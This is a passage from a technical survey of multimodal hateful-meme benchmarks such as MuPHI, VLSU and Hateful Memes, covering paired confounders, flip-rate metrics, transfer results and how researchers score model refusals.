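H-VLI uses real pictures and generates only some of the captions, and the style of those generated captions seems to partly reveal the correct label. MuPHI (Multimodal Pragmatic Harm Interpretation), which Saha and colleagues released in May 2026, uses a model to generate pictures as well as captions, so the team could keep a picture fixed while changing the caption from harmful to harmless.

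### One picture, two captions

Saha and colleagues started from 1,400 pairs of image descriptions and captions, which other researchers had written to test whether such prompts could trick image generators into producing harmful pictures. The description and caption in each pair are harmless separately, but together they amount to hate speech, physical harm, pornography or fraud. One pair adds the caption "look like a million bucks" to a description of a machine ejecting banknotes, which turns a compliment into a joke about counterfeiting.

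The team made memes from these pairs in four steps:

1. A language model discarded 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw, which left 1,289.
2. An image generator drew the pictures. At first it drew the captions too, but it often misspelled or misplaced them, so the team had it draw only the picture and added the text with ordinary software.
3. For the harmless versions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open vision-language model, wrote short positive phrases to suit each picture. Annotators chose one, and the team laid it over the same picture.
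4. Two annotators reviewed every meme and marked it "keep" or "revise". Reasons for revision included missing harm, an ambiguous combination and a meaning that depended on a particular culture.

The result is 1,630 memes, 659 harmful and 971 benign. For the skunk meme, the generator would draw a skunk, the software would add the text "love the way you smell today", and the harmless version might read "every animal has its charm".

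This procedure has two benefits. Judging a meme should require no outside knowledge, and the two versions share exactly the same picture.

The captions are less well controlled, because the harmless phrase is usually a new sentence. "Every animal has its charm" differs from the insult in topic and tone as well as in harm. The model also had instructions to write uplifting phrases of fewer than eight words and to condemn anything dangerous in the scene. A classifier could learn to recognise such phrases without using the picture.

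The two memes in a MuPHI pair always have different captions, so a text-only classifier could in principle label every meme correctly. MuPHI has no image confounders to prevent this.

The set also lacks much of what makes real memes hard, including cultural references, familiar characters and the visual habits of people who post them. Of the 96 memes in the test set, 48 are harmful and only 12 of those are hate speech, so a MuPHI score mostly measures how well a model detects other harms.

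Saha and colleagues assumed that each picture and caption was harmless on its own, because the original list was designed that way. They don't report having people rate the pictures and captions separately. They report that two annotators' explanations of why a meme was harmful or harmless were very similar, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. But the annotators were editing explanations drafted by a model, which may account for much of the similarity.

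### Asking models to describe the parts first

Saha and colleagues tested seven models on the 96 memes with three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and an explanation, and the step-by-step prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict. The decomposed prompt asked the model to describe the picture without the text, explain the text on its own, and then judge the two together.

The table gives macro-F1 out of 100 for GPT-5.5 and five of the six open models. Chance is 50.

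| Model | MuPHI, plain | MuPHI, step by step | MuPHI, decomposed | Hateful Memes, plain | Hateful Memes, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.6 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 57.0 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.3 | 55.9 | 71.1 | 55.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 48.8 | 48.3 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 45.9 | 52.6 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 52.4 |
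| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

With the plain prompt, most open models scored near or below chance because they flagged too many memes as harmful. They caught 88% to 98% of the harmful memes but correctly passed only 15% to 48% of the benign ones. The largest open model had the lowest score.

Prompting the open models to describe the parts first raised their scores on MuPHI by 17.5 points on average. Saha and colleagues conclude that these models can recognise the picture and the caption but often fail to connect them. But the wording of the prompts may explain some of the gain. The plain and step-by-step prompts asked for the "harm mechanism", which presupposes harm, while the decomposed prompt asked only for the "mechanism". That difference could matter for models whose main fault was finding harm where there was none. Repeating the test with matched wording would show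 whether the wording contributed to the gain.

On Hateful Memes, the same prompt change raised the open models' average by only about 2 points, and two of the five in the table did worse. Judging those memes often requires knowledge that describing their parts doesn't provide, and their labels use a narrower definition than "harmful".

GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, correctly classified 43 of the 48 benign memes and 35 of the 48 harmful ones. Decomposition corrected two of its errors and introduced five new ones, all on harmful memes. A net loss of three memes in 96 could easily be chance.

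Saha and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the open models' explanations with human-edited ones. At least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture and the caption adequately, but only 52% to 76% identified why the combination was harmful or harmless. In the banknote example, one model described the money and the idiom correctly, then called the meme a harmless compliment. The scores for identifying the reason partly repeat the accuracy score, since an explanation with the wrong verdict can hardly give the right reason. A stricter test is whether the verdict changes when only the caption changes, as in MuPHI, or only the picture, as in the pairs from Hateful Memes. Most models failed this test on both datasets.

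### Training on one set and testing on another

Fine-tuning raises the scores on MuPHI sharply. Saha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the labels of one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on all four datasets. The four include HarMeme, which covers COVID-19, and its companion set of political memes. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on MuPHI | Tested on Hateful Memes | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on political memes |
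|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 91.6 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 54.1 |
| Hateful Memes | 74.8 | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.1 |
| HarMeme | 74.5 | 64.7 | 76.9 | 48.9 |
| Political memes | 78.0 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 64.2 |

The model trained on MuPHI scores 92 on MuPHI's own test set but 59 on Hateful Memes, which Saha and colleagues present as poor transfer. However, the same model trained on Hateful Memes scores only 62 there, so most of the drop comes from Hateful Memes being a harder test. Training on MuPHI instead of Hateful Memes accounts for only about three points of the drop. The transfer loss is clearer on the other two sets, where the MuPHI model scores about 10 points below a model trained on each set's own data.

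The model scored at least 74 on MuPHI (first column) whatever data it trained on, and when trained on Hateful Memes it did better on MuPHI than on Hateful Memes. MuPHI seems to be the easiest of the four tests once a model has had some training on labelled memes. A small fine-tuned model also beat GPT-5.5 on it by about 10 points. Fine-tuning may teach the model to combine picture and words, but it may also teach it what MuPHI's cheerful captions look like.

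Purpose-built meme classifiers transferred worse. One, RGCL, was trained on MuPHI and scored 90.2 there but 20.1 on HarMeme. Giving the same answer for every HarMeme item would score at least 26, so RGCL must often have swapped the two classes.

The same paper proposes CHIL, a training method that rewards a model both for correct verdicts and for explanations that link the picture to the words. After CHIL training on MuPHI, Qwen2.5-VL scored 96.9 on MuPHI and 64.2 on Hateful Memes, compared with 90.2 and 58.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. The reward for explanations does not seem to have improved transfer. With a reward only for correct verdicts, the average score on unfamiliar datasets was the same for Qwen2.5-VL and slightly higher for the two other base models.

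Hateful Memes was a poor training source for CHIL. CHIL raised scores on Hateful Memes by 8.9 points on average but lowered 7 of 9 scores on other datasets. Saha and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes caused the drops.

### Labelling the parts separately

People can also label a picture and a sentence separately to confirm that each is harmless on its own. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) did this for 8,187 pairs of a photograph and a message to an AI assistant. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote search terms, the team retrieved real photographs, and a model wrote a message for each photograph to match planned levels of harm for the text alone and for the combination.

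One of the researchers then labelled each photograph as safe, borderline or unsafe. Trained annotators, usually three per item, did the same for the message and for the combination, and their agreement was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81). These human labels are a better check than H-VLI's model-generated ones. The published counts for VLSU put 52% of the photographs and 53% of the messages in the safe class, which contradicts Saha and colleagues' objection that most of the separate parts are borderline.

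The image, the text and their combination each have one of three safety levels, which allows 27 patterns, of which 17 occur. In the skunk meme's pattern, the image and the text are each safe but the combination is unsafe. The models that Palaskar and colleagues tested classified 20% to 55% of these items correctly, compared with about 90% of items in which all three are unsafe.

The first figure is based on only about 40 items, estimated from the 126 pairs of annotator judgements the paper lists for the pattern, at about three pairs per item. An accuracy of 55% on 40 items has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

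The rest of VLSU does much less to test whether models can combine picture and text. Of the 2,689 unsafe combinations, 2,401 have a message that is unsafe alone, and an unsafe message always makes the combination unsafe. A program that judged every message correctly and ignored the photographs would catch 89% of the unsafe combinations with no false alarms, for an F1 of 94. The best of 17 models scored 74.6 at separating unsafe combinations from the rest, and individual annotators scored 91 against the majority label. VLSU as a whole is hard for models, but mostly for reasons other than combining picture and text.

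Palaskar and colleagues call VLSU more challenging than three older safety benchmarks, on which the best models had F1 scores of 95 to 99.8. The comparison is unfair because the older benchmarks' published accuracies and F1 scores are consistent with each other only if every item is unsafe. A program that flagged everything would therefore score an F1 of 100 on them and 49 on VLSU.

VLSU also has no pairs. No photograph appears twice, so researchers cannot trace an error to a single changed element, as they can with confounders.

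### Rewriting the hateful caption

Models can rewrite hateful memes into harmless versions. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) made 2,479 neutral versions of memes from Hateful Memes, mainly as extra training data. One model described the picture, and another used that description and the caption to locate the hate. If it found the hate only in the caption, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the caption and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a new meme from the description.

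This method selects for unimodal hate, the opposite of MuPHI's aim. The selection also conflicts with Facebook AI's annotations. Hateful Memes has only about 2,080 unimodal hateful memes, so unless the 2,479 include repeats, at least 400 come from memes that annotators had made harmless by changing only the picture. The model evidently attributed some multimodal hate to the caption alone.

The rewritten memes also change both the caption and the picture, because Gemini redraws the picture. Singh and colleagues had reviewers examine 200 pairs, and the reviewers agreed that the caption was the source of hate in every original. Among the new versions, they found seven with no caption, others with misspellings, and one that no longer showed the disability of the person in the original picture, which changes whom the meme is about. The quality ratings covered formatting, background, caption fit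 and overall coherence. Singh and colleagues do not report how many rewrites were still hateful.

They trained text-only and image-only models with and without the new memes, and tested them on Hateful Memes. Accuracy went from 59.1% to 58.2% for BERT, which is text-only, and from 56.6% to 58.6% for ViT, which is image-only. If the test combined the two official test sets, always answering "not hateful" would score 58.7%, which would mean neither model had learned much that carried over. Qwen2-VL 7B, which takes both text and images, rose from 70.8% to 71.9%, which is within the margin of error. These results don't show whether a model could spot the rewritten captions by their style, because the test contained no rewritten captions.

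### Harm spread over several pictures or a video

The same idea works without text. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* used a language model to write harmful scenes and split each one into visual clues, one per picture, that are harmless by themselves. Image generators then drew the pictures, producing 1,434 harmful sequences, 270 of them about hate and extremism. Annotators first looked at each picture alone and then at the whole sequence. They gave a reason for every harmful label, and the team revised or removed sequences that stayed ambiguous.

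The 574 test sequences are half harmful and half safe. OpenAI's moderation service, which received each sequence as one combined image, caught 16% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 classified 85% of all sequences correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94% of the harmful ones but correctly passed only 67% of the safe ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 91% after training on the rest of the set.

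The safe sequences are controls for the set as a whole, and the paper does not describe them as edited versions of particular harmful ones. If a larger share of the harmful sequences than of the safe ones came from image generators, the trained model could be relying partly on whether the pictures were generated. A classifier given one picture at a time would test for this, but the paper does not report one.

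*ImpliHateVid* (Rehman, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,009 videos from BitChute and Odysee, two sites with little moderation. Four students, after training on 50 videos that experts had labelled, labelled 509 as implicit hate, 500 as explicit hate and 1,000 as not hateful.

Here "implicit" means indirect or coded, and the hate can lie entirely in what someone says. Rehman and colleagues did not try to confine the hate to the combination of transcript, images and audio, and their results confirm that a model can often detect it from just one of them. In separating hateful videos from others, where guessing gets 50%, a model given only the transcript was right 69% of the time, one given only the images 77%, and one given only the audio 75%. Their own system, which uses all three, reached 88%.

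Transcript length is also a clue to the label. The transcripts average 175 words for non-hateful videos and 80 to 85 for hateful ones, although the videos are of similar length, so a program might classify them quite well just by counting words.

Combining the inputs appears to help most with implicit hate, where the system's F1 was 0.66 with all three inputs and 0.30 with the transcript alone. Part of that gain came from the system labeling fewer videos explicit. It correctly identified 47 more implicit videos but 24 fewer explicit ones, and the number of test videos it classified correctly rose from about 273 to 297 out of 401.

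### How a wrong caption gives itself away

The problem of generated text came up some years ago in tests of whether models understand how the parts of a picture relate to each other. In these tests, a model has to choose between a correct caption for a photograph and a wrong one that differs slightly. Designers often produced the wrong captions by rule, swapping or replacing words.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that many of the wrong captions in existing tasks were ungrammatical or absurd. For instance, "olives and grapes on a plate" became olives and grapes "inside a plate". Choosing the caption that a text-only model rated more plausible or more grammatical beat 17 versions of CLIP on 9 of 10 tasks.

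The flaw also made a training method look better than it was. Fine-tuning CLIP on wrong captions of the same kind raised its accuracy on captions with a replaced word from 77.1% to 94.5%, nearly the human score of 95.3%. On the replaced-word captions in SugarCrepe, which Hsieh and colleagues built to avoid the flaw, the method raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Most of the apparent progress had come from recognising badly made captions.

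Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe in three steps. ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible wrong captions, and people removed any that happened to describe the picture correctly. The team then balanced what was left. For each item they computed two gaps:

gap = score of the correct caption − score of the wrong caption

For each item, they measured the gap between the correct and wrong captions in plausibility score and in grammar score. They sorted the items into cells by both gaps and kept equal numbers from each cell and its mirror image, where both gaps have the opposite sign. For example, if the correct caption is more plausible by a certain margin in 80 items and less plausible by the same margin in 20, they would keep the 20 and a random 20 of the 80. Among the items kept, plausibility then favours the wrong caption as often as the correct one.

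The two text-only models scored 49% to 50% on the finished set of 7,512 items. The balancing guarantees this result for those two models, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. A text-only model trained on the captions might still find some other regularity.

A MuPHI pair has the same structure: one picture, two captions, and a label that depends on which caption goes with it. The harmless captions are fluent, so models should not be able to identify them by grammar, but they might by their cheerful tone. Safety benchmarks have had a similar problem. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that models trained on text alone to refuse unsafe requests did well on widely used image-and-text safety benchmarks, because the text already revealed the danger. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *CSR-Bench* that the image or the text alone can drive a model's safety behaviour, and they built their items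 to require both.

### Testing a new set with one input missing

Designers can detect this problem with the text-only check that Brown and colleagues used and a matching image-only check. To interpret the scores, they need to know the highest accuracy that a model with only one input could reach under the design. The table gives this limit for groups of related memes.

| Group | Text only | Picture only |
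|---|---|---|
| One picture, a harmful and a harmless caption (MuPHI) | 100% | 50% |
| One caption, a harmful and a harmless picture | 50% | 100% |
| Triplet (Hateful Memes) | 67% | 67% |
| Crossed set of two captions and two pictures | 50% | 50% |

The design prevents the shortcut where the table lists 50%, but where it lists 100%, only a measurement can show whether the shortcut exists. If MuPHI's harmful captions are harmless by themselves and no different in style from the others, a text-only model should score about 50% on its pairs. Saha and colleagues report no text-only or image-only test. Without these tests, it is unclear how much of the 92 in their transfer table comes from combining the picture with the words.

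A few details affect the result:

- Both memes in a pair should be in the same part of the data, as with any confounders. Saha and colleagues describe MuPHI's test set as a random selection.
- Picture-only models need pictures without the printed caption, since some of them can read. Generated sets make this easy, because the picture exists before the team adds the text.
- The test should rotate through the whole dataset. A score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points on MuPHI's 96 test memes and about 1 point on all 1,630.
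- A general assistant should also judge the captions alone, without training on the set, because it may know clues that a small trained model would miss.

The same check applies to the other formats with small changes. For picture sequences, the model should receive one picture at a time, and for videos, one model should receive only the transcript's length.

If the text-only score is high, designers can balance the captions as Hsieh and colleagues did. In MuPHI this would mean scoring each caption for cheerfulness, or using the text-only model's own score, and keeping equal numbers of pairs on each side. This could remove more pairs than MuPHI can spare, since it starts with only 659 harmful memes. A better remedy is to give each harmful caption a second picture that makes it innocent, such as a well-dressed guest at a party for "look like a million bucks". An image generator can make these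 pictures cheaply, and they would give MuPHI the image confounders it lacks.

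## Scoring models on paired examples

Annotators of the Hateful Memes dataset spent much of their time making confounders, but most papers score the memes as if they were unrelated. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows a triplet of one hateful meme and two benign confounders, all of which Hate-CLIPper, a classifier built on CLIP, classified as benign. Its accuracy on the triplet is 67%, although it gave the hateful meme the same label as the confounders.

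### Four outcomes for a pair

A pair is a hateful meme and one of its confounders. A model can respond to it in four ways.

| Verdict on the skunk meme | Verdict on the roses meme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Benign | Correct flip |
| Benign | Hateful | Wrong-way flip |
| Hateful | Hateful | Both flagged |
| Benign | Benign | Both passed |

Saha and colleagues turn these outcomes into two measures:

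flip rate = pairs with two different verdicts / all pairs

correct flip rate = pairs with two right verdicts / all pairs

The difference between the overall flip rate and the correct flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model flags the benign meme and passes the hateful one. Accuracy gives half credit when a model flags both memes or passes both, so a model that never separates a pair still scores 50%, while its correct flip rate is 0.

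As a baseline, a model that tosses a coin for each meme has a flip rate of 50% and a correct flip rate of 25%, because the four possible outcomes for a pair are equally likely. Random guessing that favors either label gives a lower correct flip rate.

### Ten triplets and three models

Ten triplets contain 10 hateful memes, 10 image confounders and 10 text confounders, which make 20 pairs. Suppose three models classify them.

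- Model A flags two of the ten hateful captions wherever they appear and passes everything else.
- Model B gets five triplets entirely right and flags all 15 memes in the other five.
- Model C ignores the pictures and flags all ten hateful captions wherever they appear.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correct flip rate, all pairs | 10% | 50% | 50% |
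| Correct flip rate, picture changed | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Correct flip rate, caption changed | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Triplets entirely right | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

All three have an accuracy of 20 out of 30. A caption-only model always gets this score on complete triplets, however many of the hateful captions it flags, because each flagged caption adds one correct verdict on the hateful meme and one error on its image confounder.

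Macro-F1 distinguishes model A from the others, but it can't distinguish B from C because they catch the same number of hateful memes and raise the same number of false alarms. The overall correct flip rate can't distinguish them either. Only separate flip rates for changed pictures and changed captions reveal model C's weakness, so a single score for all pairs can also mislead.

The last row is Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure applied to triplets. It is the strictest of these scores, but an additive model could still get every triplet right.

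Flip rates also depend on the threshold. If a model scores the skunk meme 0.45 and the roses meme 0.30, a threshold of 0.5 classifies both as not hateful, even though the model ranks them correctly. For models that output scores, researchers can also report the share of pairs in which the hateful meme scores higher, which would be 50% for random guessing.

### Measured flip rates

Saha and colleagues measured flip rates on 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes, in which the picture changes, and 457 pairs from MuPHI, their set of generated memes, in which the caption changes. The flip rate was below 50% for almost every combination of model and prompt. The highest correct flip rate was 25% on Hateful Memes and 35% on MuPHI.

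The best result on Hateful Memes is therefore no higher than chance. Random guessing would give both memes in a pair the same verdict half the time, but the models usually did so more often, as a model would if it judged mainly by the caption that the two memes share.

The results cover six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Saha and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 elsewhere in the paper, but they don't say whether they ran the flip-rate test on it. They probably did not. If the 96 memes in MuPHI's test set form 48 pairs, GPT-5.5, which made 18 errors on the set, got both memes right in at least 30 pairs (62%), far more than 35%.

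The same arithmetic raises a doubt about the MuPHI figures. With the prompt that asks for a description of each part, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a macro-F1 of 75.6 on the 96 test memes. Because the classes are balanced, its accuracy must be at least as high, so it should have got at least 52% of the pairs right. No open model came near that on the 457 pairs. Either those pairs are much harder than the test memes, or the two measurements differed in some other way.

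Training changed the rates only modestly. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with CHIL, which also rewards a model for explanations that link the picture to the words. It covers the two models with complete figures, measured on test pairs.

| Model and pairs | Flip rate, ordinary → CHIL | Correct flip rate, ordinary → CHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, MuPHI | 21.5% → 25.4% | 21.3% → 25.1% |
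| Qwen2.5-VL, Hateful Memes | 18.5% → 30.9% | 16.3% → 20.6% |
| InternVL3, MuPHI | 59.5% → 59.7% | 59.3% → 59.7% |
| InternVL3, Hateful Memes | 31.3% → 31.6% | 28.8% → 29.3% |

The largest gain in correct flip rate was 5.4 points, for a third model, Qwen3-VL, on Hateful Memes. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL's flip rate rose by 12.4 points but its correct flip rate rose by only 4.3, so about two thirds of the increase consisted of flips in the wrong direction. Together, the two rates show that CHIL made Qwen2.5-VL more sensitive to the picture but not much better at judging what it meant.

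### Scores on Hateful Memes since 2020

Most published results are overall scores. Kiela and colleagues report that the winner of the 2020 competition had an AUROC of 0.845 and an accuracy of 73.2% on the unseen test set. That accuracy is less than 11 percentage points higher than that of a program that always answers "not hateful". According to DrivenData's *Hateful Memes*, the organisers' summary, the top five had accuracies of 70% to 75%, compared with under 65% for the best baseline in the original paper.

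Later gains came partly from training directly on near-copies. Mei and colleagues noticed in 2023 that Hate-CLIPper gave a hateful meme and its confounder almost the same embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input. Their method, retrieval-guided contrastive learning (RGCL), searches the training set for two memes very similar to the one in hand. One has the same label. The other has the opposite label and is often a confounder. Training then reduces this loss:

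loss = −log( e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + sum of e^s₋) )

Here s₊ is the similarity to the meme with the same label, and each s₋ is the similarity to a meme with the opposite label, including others in the same training batch. The loss falls as the skunk meme moves towards other hateful memes and away from the rose meme.

RGCL raised Hate-CLIPper's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.870 and its accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. Mei and colleagues also classified each test meme by a vote among its nearest training memes, which goes wrong if a hateful meme is close to its harmless copies. The vote's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, which suggests that RGCL moved some hateful memes away from their harmless copies. A correct flip rate would have measured this directly.

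In 2025, Mei and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen2-VL 7B, a general vision-language model. Its accuracy was 63.2% without training on memes, 78.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.1% with their method. That is close to the 84.7% that trained annotators scored, though their score probably predates the corrected labels.

General assistants not trained on the task score lower. The table lists them beside the trained systems. A dash means the source gives no figure for that measure.

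| Model | Source | Memes tested | AUROC | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner, 2020 | Kiela and colleagues | Unseen test | 0.845 | 73.2% | – |
| Hate-CLIPper with RGCL, 2023 | Mei and colleagues | Split not named in the results table | 0.870 | 78.8% | – |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, trained, 2025 | Mei and colleagues | Split not named in the results table | 0.911 | 82.1% | – |
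| GPT-4o, untrained, 2025 | Mei and colleagues | Split not named in the results table | – | 65.0% | – |
| GPT-4o, untrained, 2026 | Sun and colleagues | Seen development | – | 73.8% | – |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained, 2026 | Sun and colleagues | Seen development | – | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained, 2026 | Sun and colleagues | Seen test | – | 75.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5, untrained, 2026 | Saha and colleagues | 500 memes, probably seen development | – | – | 71.7 |
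| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, CHIL, 2026 | Saha and colleagues | The same 500 memes | – | – | 78.5 |

The rows do not show a trend, because the measures differ and the splits contain different proportions of hateful examples. Scores for the same model also vary between papers. GPT-4o's accuracy is 65.0% in one and 73.8% in another, and differences in prompts and splits may explain the gap.

It is often hard to tell which split a paper's scores come from. Saha and colleagues say they used the official test sets, but their Hateful Memes set has 500 items, the size of the seen development set. Sun and colleagues say they used the development set because the test labels are withheld, but the same paper also reports test-set scores. Their development-set results include 77.3% for a fine-tuned LLaVA, a figure taken from the 2023 paper by Mei and colleagues, whose results table does not identify the split.

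Two models with similar accuracy can make different errors on the same memes. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini differ in accuracy by less than one point on the seen development set. Their published accuracy and recall imply that GPT-4o caught 78% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 30% of the benign ones, while GPT-5-mini caught 58% and wrongly flagged 12%.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5, so its 71.7 understates what current AI can do on these memes. The table also lacks pair scores for the newer assistants, which would show how they handle confounders.

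### Refusals

An assistant may refuse to judge a meme, and its score then depends on how researchers handle the refusals. Sun and colleagues excluded them, which made GPT-5 look much better on the hard posts in H-VLI, their benchmark of implicit hate. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, counted every refusal as a "hateful" verdict with a confidence of 0.9.

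One study tested GPT-4o mini on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set. Excluding invalid items and responses that couldn't be parsed left 487, of which 144 (30%) were refusals. The study's table of right and wrong verdicts is labelled as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, so it must include them.

That table can be used to compare the possible scoring rules. It lists 113 hateful and 104 benign memes as flagged. The flagged memes include all 144 refusals, so between 40 and 113 of the refusals were for hateful memes. Because the exact number is unknown, the scores under two of the rules are ranges.

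| Treatment of the 144 refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as "hateful" | 76% |
| Leave them out | 75% to 97% |
| Count them as errors | 53% to 68% |
| For comparison: always answer "not hateful" | 74% |

The same responses can therefore give the model an excellent score or a lower score than a program that ignores its input. Counting refusals as "hateful" also rewards a model for refusing when much of the benchmark is hateful, and a platform that did this would remove many harmless posts.

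To find what caused the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent GPT-4o mini the picture from each refused meme alone, with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 and analysed the other 72. They attribute the original refusals to the picture in the first group and to the text in the second, and conclude that separate filters block memes before the model can process picture and text together.

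The evidence for the second group is weak. The captions were not sent alone, so the combination may have caused some of those refusals. The request also changed from finding hate to describing a picture, which could explain some of the difference.

Confounders offer a better test. A filter that reacts only to the picture should refuse both the skunk meme and the skunk photograph with the harmless remark. A filter that reacts only to the caption should refuse both the skunk meme and the roses with the same caption. A model that refuses only the skunk meme is either responding to the combination of picture and caption or behaving inconsistently, and repeating the request would help show which.

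Missing answers may also affect papers that don't discuss them. *Beyond Accuracy*, an August 2026 study of LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, reports precision and recall for each class on the 500 memes of the seen development set. Claude 3 Haiku's figures under the plain prompt are consistent only if about 140 memes (28%) received no usable verdict. Recall seems to count those memes as missed, while precision ignores them. The corresponding share for LLaVA-7B with three worked examples in the prompt is about 15%. The other six combinations of model and prompt show no sign of missing verdicts.

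### What to report

*Beyond Accuracy* also shows how much an average score over all memes leaves out. Its sample includes all five types of meme, but the paper doesn't report scores by type. The researchers instead read the models' explanations and describe five patterns of error. Some models changed their verdict when the prompt included examples, gave the right verdict for a wrong reason, or misread the context. Others reacted to a sensitive word or missed coded hate.

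Pair scores could show how common two of these patterns are. A model that reacts to a word in the caption flags both the hateful meme and its image confounder, while one that reads everything literally flags neither. GPT-4o mini had the best F1 on hateful memes of the four models, 0.59 with the plain prompt and 0.62 with examples, but those figures do not show which confounders it got wrong.

A report of scores on a benchmark with confounders should therefore contain:

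- **The test itself.** This means the exact split, the version of the labels, the prompt and any training on the benchmark's own data. A copied score should come with its original split, or stay out of the table.
- **The majority baseline.** Always answering "not hateful" scores 50% on the seen development set of Hateful Memes, 51% on the seen test set and 62.5% on the unseen test set.
- **Text-only and image-only scores.** These belong beside the full model's score on the same memes, with the printed captions removed for the image-only version.
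- **Accuracy for each type of meme.** The number of memes should accompany each figure. On the 190 image confounders of the seen test set, a score of 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so small differences between models on one type mean little.
- **Pair scores.** Researchers should give the flip rate and the correct flip rate separately for changed pictures and changed captions, along with the shares of pairs in which the model flagged both memes or passed both.
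- **Refusals and unusable answers.** Their number should appear for each type of meme. The main score should count them as errors, and a second score can leave them out to show how well the model judges when it answers.

The released files for Hateful Memes do not include the types or pairs, so researchers have to reconstruct them before scoring. Miyanishi and Nguyen matched 78 image confounders in the seen development set. With a sample of that size, a correct flip rate of 50% has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a good model from a poor one but too large to distinguish two similar models. Designers of a new benchmark can make this reconstruction unnecessary by publishing a group number and a type for every meme, with a scoring program that calculates all these figures from one file of verdicts.
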